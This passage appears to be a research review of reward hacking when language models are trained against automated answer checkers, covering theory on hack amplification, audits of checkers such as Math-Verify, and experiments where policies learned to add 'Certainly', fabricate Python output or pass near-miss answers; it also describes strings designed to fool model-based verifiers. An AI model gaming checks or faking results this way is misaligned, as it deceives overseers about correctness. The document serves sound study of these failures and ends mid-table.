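The expression containing q is the hack bias. Hacks make up a fraction q of the rewarded responses, so they contribute to the update in that proportion. The hack bias is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common if the directions stay the same.

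The other expression is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. For example, a policy might learn to write shorter solutions because its long ones run out of space before boxing an answer. If its hacks are shorter still, this change could favour them even more than correct solutions. Leakage can also be negative enough to shrink the hacked share despite the hack bias.

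Moya and colleagues give an example with one problem and three possible responses, one in each group, whose scores can change independently. The leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if q is above one half. Suppose the policy hacks the problem 1% of the time. Training reduces the hacked share if the policy also solves the problem 30% of the time, but the hack takes over if it solves the problem only 0.1% of the time. This happens because the checker rewards both responses equally, so training favors the more common one. Rad and colleagues found that, among good ways of answering, the one that starts with the highest probability similarly drives out the others.

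If the checker also rejects some correct answers, the hack has the higher average reward. Exact gradient ascent on the three scores would then eventually favour the hack even if it started out rare, though this would take longer for a rarer hack.

Real policies use the same weights for every problem, so a trick that earns reward on hard problems can spread to easy ones. Moya and colleagues simulated policies with shared weights on simple one-step tasks. With an initial hacked share of 10%, correctness rose with reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Hacks that began as a minority could therefore become more common, unlike in the three-response example.

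The same team trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, it accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. However, the team had first fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30% were hacks, and every prompt contained a hint with a wrong answer that would pass. The experiment therefore shows how thoroughly training can amplify an exploit that is already common, but it didn't test whether a policy would find a rare exploit.

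### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues also prove three limits on what a developer could learn from the training record alone. They define the record broadly, to include every prompt, response and verdict, the model's weights and gradients, and anything calculated from them.

An alarm based only on the training record can't reliably detect hacks. Two worlds could have the same problems, checker and initial policy, but in one every accepted answer is correct and in the other some are wrong. Training doesn't depend on whether accepted answers are correct, so it produces the same record in both worlds. Such an alarm will therefore go off equally often in each, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

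Knowing that hacks exist isn't enough to identify them either. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one of the two worlds and a hack in the other. The records still match. Any label a monitor gives an accepted answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the monitor's error rate on that answer is at least one half in at least one world.

The same swap limits attempts to control hacking. If an adjustment to training reduces hacks and preserves correct answers in one world, it reduces correct answers and preserves hacks in the other. A method that uses only the record therefore cannot guarantee the first outcome in both worlds.

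One such method penalizes drift from a reference copy. It measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. The probability of a hack can differ from its value in the reference copy by at most √(K/2). This limit is 10 percentage points at K = 0.02, but at K = 2 it is 100 points, which rules nothing out. Even a tight limit restricts good changes as much as bad ones.

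These proofs treat correctness as an arbitrary label, but in mathematics the problem determines the answer. Someone who can solve the problem about four points on a circle can rule out any world in which 1/8 is the right answer. Moya and colleagues accept that such knowledge can get around the limits. A developer who reads the responses and finds that a single colon earns rewards will know that something is wrong. But a smooth reward curve under a hardened checker can't by itself show that the hardening worked.

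### What audits add

An audit shows whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to add an adjustment to each update that makes the audited hacks less likely. They first remove the part of the adjustment that would change how fast acceptance grows, so any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

If the audits cover every hack the policy produces and training pushes against them strongly enough, hacks become rarer and correct answers more common. In the digit task, auditing every accepted response brought correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter brought it to 95.2%. Partial auditing can work because training against some hacks also discourages similar ones.

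Rare exploits are harder to control by auditing accepted responses. If an auditor checks a random quarter of accepted responses, training will reward an exploit three times on average before the auditor first sees it. If the auditor checks 1%, the average is 99.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that don't fully hold in mathematics. Moya and colleagues assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer, but rule-based checkers do so fairly often. If that assumption fails, the condition under which the hacked share grows still applies among accepted responses, but correctness may no longer be guaranteed to rise. They also assume that the checker stays fixed, so their equations describe the periods between repairs but not the repairs.

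Their third assumption is gradient flow, under which the weights change continuously along the exact gradient, computed over all possible responses. Under this assumption, a hack with a probability of one in a million has a tiny influence from the start. In real training, it has no influence as a rewarded response until the policy samples it.

### Waiting for a rare trigger

Simple arithmetic, not taken from any of these papers, gives a rough estimate of the delay. If each training step samples 256 rollouts and the probability of the trigger stays constant, the trigger first appears after an average of 1 / (256 × probability) steps.

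| Chance per rollout | Average wait | Chance of appearing within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 39 steps | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 391 steps | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,906 steps | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 39,063 steps | 2.5% |

If hardening removes a one-in-ten-thousand trigger and leaves only a one-in-a-million trigger, the average wait for a trigger increases from 39 steps to about 3,900. A 1,000-step test run would then probably not produce the remaining trigger. But if a more capable policy is 100 times more likely to produce it, the wait drops back to 39 steps.

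After an exploit first appears, how strongly training reinforces it depends on the other rollouts in its group. If it is the only one of eight rollouts to earn the reward, its advantage is 2.65, the same as for a lone correct answer. If four others also earn the reward, its advantage is only 0.77. The exploit is therefore reinforced more than three times as strongly on a problem that the policy otherwise fails, where it is also the only source of training signal.

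One reward may not be enough to make a trigger common. If each rewarded appearance doubled the probability of a one-in-a-million trigger, the average wait for the first appearance would be 3,906 steps, then 1,953 for the next, then 977 and so on, for a total of less than 8,000. If each reward raised the probability by only a tenth, the total would be about 43,000. The size of the increase depends partly on the trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the rollouts that contain it.

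The probability that a policy produces an undiscovered trigger can also fall while the policy learns other things. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that a policy will concentrate on a few ways of answering, which could make the trigger even rarer. If the trigger's probability began at one in a million and halved every 500 steps, it would have only about a 17% chance of ever appearing, even if training never ended. More training makes discovery certain only if the trigger remains likely enough.

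### The postponement argument

The argument that hardening only delays exploitation needs three premises:

1. Some wrong answers still earn the reward after hardening.
2. The policy can produce their triggers often enough for training to encounter them.
3. The reward makes those triggers more common.

If all three hold, a sufficiently long run will exploit the checker.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which predates the current work on answer checkers, calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. By this definition, accepting a single wrong answer is enough to make a checker's reward hackable in principle. Suppose a policy that sometimes answers correctly becomes 1 percentage point less likely to do so, 2 points more likely to give the accepted wrong answer, and 1 point less likely to give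 answers the checker rejects. The checker's average reward then rises by a point, while correctness falls by a point.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for policies that can vary their probabilities freely. Apart from constant rewards, the only unhackable proxy is one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This holds even among policies that already score almost perfectly on the proxy. For finite sets of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies exist under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. However, a developer can't tell from this whether a particular checker is one.

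The theorem gives the postponement argument only limited support, because it proves that a worse policy with a higher reward exists, but not that training will lead there. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan reject the definition of an unhackable proxy as too restrictive, since almost no imperfect reward could satisfy it.

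Hardening a verifier fully prevents training from amplifying its errors only if it removes every error. This is possible for some parts of a checker, such as a comparison of whole numbers, but difficult to establish for the whole program. Hardening can still help if the remaining errors are triggered only by answers that the policy rarely produces. It does not change how training reinforces those errors, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns the same reward as a correct one.

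A stronger policy may produce triggers that a weaker one almost never would. But it also solves more problems correctly, so an exploit has a smaller advantage and competes with more correct answers. Whether a stronger policy is more likely to exploit a given checker is therefore an empirical question.

### The precedent of learned reward models

The best-known measurements of a reward failing under optimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised policies against the imitations. The gold reward first rose and then fell, even though the imitation's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

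R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gold reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α, so their peak came later. Under the formula, the curve still peaks eventually for any β above zero, which matches the postponement argument.

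The delay can be enormous, though. If α/β is 3, the peak comes at d ≈ 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55. Halving β moves the peak to d ≈ 148, a divergence of about 22,000. These values are illustrative, and nobody should trust the fitted curve that far out, but they show that an improvement that only delays failure might delay it beyond the end of any practical run.

According to Gao and colleagues, independent noise in the reward model's scores makes the gold reward rise more slowly than those scores but, under their assumptions, never makes it fall. They think the gold reward falls mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Penalising KL divergence didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

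In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at nearly the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between the gold reward and the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and warned that the pattern might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found abrupt changes in some other reinforcement-learning environments.

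The comparison with answer checkers is also limited because they give a different kind of reward. A learned reward model gives a graded score, so a policy can move towards an exploit through many small improvements. A rule-based checker gives only 1 or 0. Part of a trigger usually scores 0, so the policy must produce the whole trigger by chance before training can reinforce it. A hardened checker may therefore show no decline for thousands of steps and then fail quickly, rather than gradually as in Gao and colleagues' measurements.

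## Audits of answer checkers on fixed sets of answers

Researchers can measure a checker's errors without training a policy. They collect answers, establish which ones match their references, run the checker and count its wrong verdicts. They usually summarise the result as precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, so false negatives lower it. Rule-based checkers tend to have very high precision and noticeably lower recall. High precision is useful when training against a checker, but training changes the set of answers that the checker has to judge.

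### Rewriting answers so that the verdict is known

Someone normally has to judge whether each answer is correct, and the judge can be wrong too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by using rules to rewrite the reference answer. Some rules, such as adding a newline, can't change the answer's meaning, so a checker that rejects the result has made a false negative. Accepting the result is a false positive when the rule does change the meaning, such as by adding 1 to a whole number.

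Xin applied 43 rules, in 14 categories, to 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and Big-Math (a large training collection). Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the datasets' answers. Four checkers then produced 307,420 verdicts. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, the default, which reads LaTeX, and one restricted to plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth was a generic cascade, which Xin doesn't attribute to any library, that tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then SymPy.

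| Checker | Equivalent rewrites tested | Accepted | Accepted without the generated references | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| SymPy cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 88.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 84.1% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain | 22,953 | 53.8% | 57.5% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

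The checkers' scores range from 53.8% to 95.2%. The paper describes this as a spread on identical inputs, which isn't quite right, because Xin scored each checker only on the categories its design covers. Without the generated references, the range narrows and the top two checkers change places. A gap of about 30 points remains, which is far too large to come from differences between the test sets.

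The cascade never rejected an equivalent rewrite, but it crashed on 12.7% of them and returned no verdict. Xin counts crashes separately because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer of some kind would otherwise appear to have a false positive rate of zero. In a training run, the surrounding code assigns a reward to each crash, and an audit of the comparison alone does not test that code.

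### Full stops and configurations

With its default settings, Math-Verify accepted the LaTeX for one half but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a newline. Xin concludes that the failures are mostly "string hygiene, not grammar" and that developers could fix most of them easily.

But the figure of 93.0% depends heavily on the mix of tests. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 15,704 of the 31,266 rewrites, and default Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of those. It rejected rewritten sets about as often (37.5%), but there were only 634 of them, so they contributed 3.8% of the failures. On a dataset full of sets and intervals, the ranking could be quite different. A full stop may also matter less in training, since a checker that extracts only the contents of the box discards punctuation outside it. Xin acknowledges that real models don't produce the rewrites in equal proportions.

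The default and plain configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, although some of those pairs belonged to categories that the plain version isn't meant to handle. The default accepted all 326 answers in scientific notation, and the plain version accepted none. For boxed answers, the default accepted 75.1% and the plain version 8.0%. A paper that names Math-Verify but not its configuration therefore doesn't specify the reward. Whether an exploit appears may also depend on a setting that the paper doesn't mention.

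### Off by one from ten thousand upwards

The false positive that Gupta and Joshi recount, in which a checker accepts large answers that are off by one, comes from the numerical stage of the cascade. That stage accepts an answer a for a reference r if

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

If a is r + 1, the left side is 1, and the condition holds exactly when r is at least 10,000. Xin's tests match the arithmetic. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with references of 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate of 16.0% (206 out of 1,287) is therefore just the share of references in the set that are at or above the threshold. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

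The only checker that accepted every equivalent rewrite it could judge was also the only one that accepted these wrong answers. Both results come from its tolerance, because it accepts any difference within the allowed margin, whatever the cause.

The error can also be more serious than a miscount by one, because the accepted range grows with the reference. At 1,000,000, every whole number within 100 passes. Suppose a problem asks for the number of ways to give 30 different books to three people so that each person gets at least one. The correct answer is

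3³⁰ − 3 × 2³⁰ + 3

An answer of 3³⁰ ignores the condition that everyone gets a book, but it is only about 0.0016% too high, so the checker accepts it. Enough such rewards could teach a policy to leave out correction terms on problems with large answers, though it would still have to find the main term.

Xin doesn't propose a patch. Requiring an exact match whenever the reference is a whole number would remove the error, but it could reject correct answers when the reference is rounded. If the exact answer to a compound-interest problem is 1,234,567.80 and the dataset stores 1,234,568, the patched checker would reject the exact answer. It may also reject 99,999.99999999999, which floating-point arithmetic can produce instead of 100,000.

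A less strict patch would keep the tolerance but also require a difference of less than 0.5. Both of those answers would then pass, while any wrong whole number would still fail. The drawback is that the checker would accept 20,000.4 for a count of 20,000, though few policies would gain anything by giving that answer.

Developers might instead tighten the tolerance. Going from 0.0001 to 0.000000001 would move the threshold for the off-by-one error from ten thousand to one billion, but it would also make the checker reject 3.1416 for π. For this bug at least, exact comparison removes the error, whereas a tighter tolerance moves it to larger numbers and only delays its discovery.

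### Audits of real responses

Rewritten references show which errors a checker can make, but not how often a model's answers cause them. To measure how often, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected 2,000 responses per dataset from several models. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference. The recall figures below are for responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of those models.

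| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

Precision was above 99% in every case except Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, where it was 98.8%. Recall was lowest on the same dataset, and was lower for responses from stronger models than for those from weaker models. One of the rejected answers was n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, where the reference wrote the same quantity as a binomial coefficient, "n choose 4".

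The human check of GPT-4o's labels covered 200 examples from each of the four datasets and 200 from a science dataset. The two annotators followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.91 on Skywork-OR1 to 0.96 on DeepScaleR. The labels are good enough to show that a checker misses 12% or 22% of correct answers, but not to distinguish a precision of 98.8% from 100%, because a few labelling mistakes could account for the whole difference.

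Precision also depends on how often the model is right. If 700 of 1,000 responses are correct, a checker with 88% recall and 98.8% precision accepts 616 correct answers and about 7.5 wrong ones, which is 2.5% of the 300 wrong answers. If the problems are harder and only 100 of 1,000 responses are correct, a checker with the same error rates accepts 88 correct answers and about 22 wrong ones, so its precision drops to 80%. A single rewarded rollout also gets the largest advantage on these harder problems. Precision measured on a strong model's responses may therefore overstate the checker's precision on hard problems, where false positives do the most harm.

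Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked only at rejected answers. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote four responses to each problem in a version of Big-Math with over 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training code, rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models rechecked these responses, and 87,000 (38.5%) were judged correct by both. The team read 200 of the 87,000 and found that one had been misjudged.

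The abstract of *TinyV* gives the 38.5% as a share of the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejections. The model gave four responses to each of 250,000 problems, so the 87,000 correct answers that Prime Verifier rejected were less than 9% of the million responses. If nearly all the responses it accepted were correct, it rejected about 10% of correct answers, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found for other checkers. Later work has repeated the figure without its definition. Xin credits a false-negative rate of about 38% to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which had quoted it from *TinyV*.

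In Xu and colleagues' data, the most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences of notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. Xin instead found errors caused by full stops and newlines. The checkers were different, but the results probably differ mainly because Xin chose how many answers of each kind to test, while Xu and colleagues used whatever answers a model wrote.

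Cai and colleagues report their own counts for 500 MATH problems answered by Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Judge | Correct answers refused | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 | 0 |
| Language model | 81 | 168 |

The paper's error rates are percentages of all 500 answers. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% and wrongly accepted none, while the language model checker wrongly rejected 16.2% and wrongly accepted 33.6%. If about 260 of the answers were correct, which is roughly the accuracy the paper reports for the model that wrote them, the rule-based checker rejected about one in five correct answers, and the language model checker accepted about 70% of the wrong ones. One response it accepted consisted mostly of repeated empty answer boxes.

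The same team also estimated the checker's false negatives during training by sending a tenth of its rejections to TinyV, a small language model that Xu and colleagues trained to detect such errors. TinyV overturned 23% of those rejections in one run and 27% in another. Nobody checked the reversals against a more reliable judge, so some may have been mistakes.

### Accidental errors and selected ones

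These audits are strong evidence that ordinary wrong answers seldom get past a rule-based checker. A model that miscounts or drops a sign usually gets a value clearly different from the reference, so the checker rejects it. At the start of a training run, nearly all of the reward therefore goes to correct answers, which is a sound argument for rule-based rewards.

An audit on a fixed set of answers is much weaker evidence about a checker's precision later in the training run than about its precision on similar answers, because training favours answers that pass. If one wrong answer in 100,000 contains a trigger that always makes the checker accept it, an audit of 2,000 wrong answers has only a 2% chance of including such an answer. Without one, the measured precision would be excellent even if training later made the trigger common.

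When an audit finds no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is still about 3/n. Cai and colleagues' checker accepted none of about 240 wrong answers, so its false positive rate for that model could be as high as 1.2%. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the checker would have to reject about three million wrong answers without accepting any, and the R1-Zero run was long enough for triggers that rare to appear.

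The best demonstration that precision and robustness can come apart involves model-based verifiers. Huang and colleagues took 471 problems and replaced the answers with strings designed to fool a verifier, such as a lone bracket, gibberish, or a statement that the answer is correct. They used 13 types of string. Two of the verifiers they tested had nearly identical precision on the four datasets:

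| Verifier | Precision on ordinary answers | Designed strings accepted, by type |
|---|---|---|
| general-verifier, which writes out its reasoning first | 98.0% to 99.7% | 3.6% to 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives only a verdict | 98.9% to 99.7% | 0% to 1.1% |

The last column covers the six types that the paper presents as representative. Math-Verify's precision on the same datasets was 98.8% to 99.9%, about the same as for both of these. The precision figures alone would have given no reason to prefer one verifier to the other.

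These attacks don't show that Math-Verify has a similar weakness, because Huang and colleagues ran them only on model-based verifiers, and a program that parses an expression can't be persuaded by a sentence about how correct the answer is. Unlike a language model, a rule-based checker can also be evaluated by reading its code. A developer can read the line that sets the tolerance and work out which answers it will accept, including ones that no model has ever written. A high precision score can't replace this inspection.

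### What an adversarial audit would have to add

An adversarial audit starts from wrong answers and searches for ways to get them accepted. Xin's off-by-one test is a small example that uses only one kind of change. A fuller audit would try answers that list several candidates, responses with more than one box, undefined values, expressions copied from the question, and expressions that take too long to simplify. It would have to run the whole reward function, from raw response to reward, because a fault in extraction or crash handling can result in a reward for a wrong answer that the comparison step would have rejected.

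The auditor should also find out how much information a policy needs to use each trigger. A simple test would be to submit each of Xin's 4,990 reference answers as an answer to all the others, which takes about 25 million comparisons. The checker should reject every pair except the few that are equal in value. If some string passes against hundreds of unrelated references, a policy can use it to earn rewards without solving anything. The auditor could also test empty boxes, stray symbols and malformed LaTeX this way.

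Hand-written attacks only cover what the auditor thinks of, so a policy should do some of the searching. The auditor can shuffle the references, so that each problem is paired with the answer to a different one, and then train a policy against the checker. Solving the problems then brings almost no reward, so reward can rise only if the policy learns to guess common answers, such as 1 or 2, or finds a trigger that works whatever the reference is. The auditor can calculate how much reward the best fixed guess would get and treat anything above that as a likely exploit. This method would miss the tolerance error, which only rewards wrong answers close to the reference. To find errors like that, the auditor would have to keep the true references and look for wrong answers that pass.

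The auditor would then need to estimate how often the policy produces each trigger, before training and at later checkpoints. A trigger that appears once in 10,000 rollouts is an urgent problem, but one that no policy has ever produced may not be. Training won't necessarily find an attack that works, as Huang and colleagues saw with one of their model-based verifiers.

Rerunning the old attacks on a repaired checker shows little about its robustness, because the developer wrote the patch to stop them. For a more informative test, the auditor would have to withhold some types of attack from the developer or run a new search against the patched checker. If the search finds nothing, the report should also give the number of attempts and the model that made them. A failed search of 100,000 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter policy is some evidence that the checker would withstand a short training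 run with a similar policy, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand a stronger policy trained for millions of rollouts.

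## Experiments with errors planted in the checker

An audit can list a checker's errors, but it can't show how they will affect a training run. To study that, researchers can start with a checker that is always right, plant an error in it, and train a policy against the altered checker. They know what triggers the error, and they can use the original checker to see how many of the rewarded answers are correct.

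### Decimal sums and faulty rules

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute each answer, so the checker was reliable before they added the errors.

They trained two base models (models without instruction tuning), Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each of the 500 steps used 64 new problems with four rollouts per problem, 256 in total. The correct checker scored the same rollouts without influencing training. In runs where the correct checker also supplied the reward, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to around 90%.

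Some of the planted errors were random, as in Rad and colleagues' experiments. The others depended on the response:

- Format rules rejected correct answers that contained a certain LaTeX marker, which opens a displayed formula, or those that lacked it.
- A language rule rejected every answer written in English.
- Near-miss rules accepted wrong answers that differed from the reference by less than 10%, or by less than 100%.
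- Keyword rules accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly", or the word "python".

The near-miss rules resemble the real tolerance flaw that lets large answers pass when they are off by one, but the rules' margins are at least a thousand times wider. The keyword rules imitate language-model judges that a single token can fool.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

After training, the team tested each policy on 500 new problems, with 16 attempts at each. The table gives the average percentage of correct attempts.

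| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
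| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic false negatives only delay training, meaning that the policy learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate. Qwen's results fit this, since it finished within 3.4 points of the clean run in all six cases. OLMo's fit less well, because random rejection of half the correct answers left it 13.5 points behind. A longer run might have closed the gap, but the team lowered the learning rate towards zero by the end of training, so these runs can't show whether it would have.

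Policies can often learn to avoid a systematic false negative. When the checker rejected answers with the LaTeX marker, the policy stopped using the marker and then learned normally. Even the language rule, which at first rejected nearly every correct answer, only delayed learning for longer. Qwen got past the rule by switching to Chinese, and OLMo did so by adding repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misclassify its responses.

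The near-miss rules caused a plateau, meaning that accuracy rose and then stalled below the level of a clean run. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave, so the four rollouts on a problem usually earned the same reward and the policy had little to learn from. The policies didn't adopt the easiest exploit. With the 100% margin, any tiny positive number passes whenever the sum is positive, yet Qwen still got two thirds of the sums right. Approximate calculation already earned nearly the full reward, so switching to an easier trick would have gained little.

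The "Certainly" rule also caused a plateau. The policies put the word in front of an otherwise ordinary solution. Qwen could still solve 90.0% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training, so its reliability had dropped more than its ability to solve them. The gap was larger for OLMo, which solved 82.6% compared with 96.2% after clean training.

The "python" rule caused a collapse, in which accuracy falls during training. The policies learned to write Python code for the sum and then make up its output, since they couldn't run it. For the sum above, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The checker rewarded these responses anyway, and the policies lost nearly all their ability to do the task.

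These patterns held across three random seeds and, with small differences, two other training algorithms. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps showed them too.

### Which triggers spread

To find out why one word stalls training and another ruins it, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 more OLMo policies. Each faced a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. The team compared the phrases by how often the untrained policy used them and by their conditional advantage:

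C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) × (sum of A\*(y) over all responses y in Sₜ)

Here Sₜ is the set of responses that contain the phrase t, and A\*(y) is the advantage response y would have if the correct checker set the rewards. Conditional advantage therefore measures whether responses containing t tend to be better or worse than the policy's other responses.

Suppose a policy solves 20% of problems and all the problems are equally hard. The standard deviation of the correct rewards is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. A correct response then has an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and a wrong one has −0.2/0.4 = −0.5. If responses with the phrase are correct 30% of the time, its conditional advantage is

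0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25

If they are correct only 15% of the time, it is −0.125. The measured values for four of the phrases are about this size, so fairly weak links with correctness can go with very different outcomes:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | Uses the phrase at each addition and calculates correctly |
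| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | Begins its working with the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeats the prompt instead of answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Solves the problem without the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread and cause a plateau, even when they were less common at the start. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse if they were common and to disappear if they were less common.

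The phrase's disappearance is surprising because the faulty checker rewarded every response that contained it. Egashira and colleagues explain that correct rewards don't reinforce such phrases, but the policy never received correct rewards separately from the faulty ones. A fuller explanation may be that correct solutions supplied most of the reward at the start, and learning to write them moved the policy away from the phrase. Moya and colleagues' model allows for this when its leakage term is negative and the hack is still uncommon.

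This experiment provides little evidence about very rare triggers. The team considered only phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained policy's responses, so even the rarest would appear in about 13 of the first 256 rollouts. The results might be quite different for a phrase that appears in only one response in a million.

### Why a low initial error rate doesn't make a checker safe

Qwen still reached 82.2% accuracy with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, an error rate that would look terrible in an audit. The "python" checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, but it ruined the run. Its false positive rate was low only because the untrained policy seldom used the word "python", and the policy used it more often after training.

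Egashira and colleagues also tested one-sided near-miss rules, which cut the accepted range in half by allowing only overestimates or only underestimates. These rules accept fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided rule, but they did more harm, especially to OLMo.

The likely reason is that accepting only overestimates moves the safest target. If the reference is 79.637 and the margin is 10%, the two-sided rule accepts answers from about 71.7 to 87.6. A policy that calculates imprecisely does best by aiming for the correct answer, in the middle of that range. The one-sided rule accepts only answers from about 79.6 to 87.6, so the same policy does better by aiming for about 83.6, which is wrong.

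The same flaw can also affect two policies differently. The team repeated the tests with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It never wrote "python" during training, so the keyword rule that ruined the base models did not harm it. Near-miss rules harmed it more than they harmed the base models, because it could already produce nearly correct answers. Most of the margins made its accuracy collapse, but when the team reduced the margin to 0.0001, training plateaued instead.

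The real tolerance flaw has the same margin of 0.0001, so this planted error is the closest to one a developer might leave in a checker. But the task makes the flaw unusually easy to exploit. The terms have at least three decimal places, so the policy can round or miscalculate the last digits on almost any problem and still pass. In a dataset of whole-number answers, the flaw matters only when the reference answer is large.

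An error may also become harmless if exploiting it earns a reward less often. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about step 100. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the word at all.

A difference in expected reward may explain the recovery. A policy that solves 85% of problems gets more reward by solving them than by using a trigger that works 80% of the time. A patch that blocks a trigger only half the time could therefore be enough on problems the policy usually solves. On a problem it solves 1% of the time, however, using the patched trigger would still yield fifty times as much reward on average as trying to solve it.

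### Bringing back the correct checker

Egashira and colleagues also tried switching between the faulty checker and the correct one. Using the correct checker once every ten steps made the plateaus more like delays. With "python", that schedule only slowed the collapse slightly, and they had to use the correct checker every second step to prevent it.

In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty checker then rewarded almost every response, which gave the policy nothing to learn from, so nearly all the learning came from the occasional steps with the correct checker. Because the policy kept the trigger, the false positive rate still rose to nearly 100% even as accuracy improved. Someone who saw only the better accuracy could wrongly conclude that the policy had stopped using the exploit.

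### Seven faulty verifiers and one exact score

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a task outside mathematics. Access rules allow or block an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email, based on ten features such as the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model has to explain each decision. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can work out exactly which features a decision depends on. The program gives the top score of 1 to an explanation that cites those features and no others.

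The team first fine-tuned the model on example explanations, after which it scored 0.731 on unseen access rules. They then trained it for 150 steps against either the exact verifier or one of seven degraded ones. In every run, the exact verifier also scored every rollout.

| Verifier | Its flaw | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
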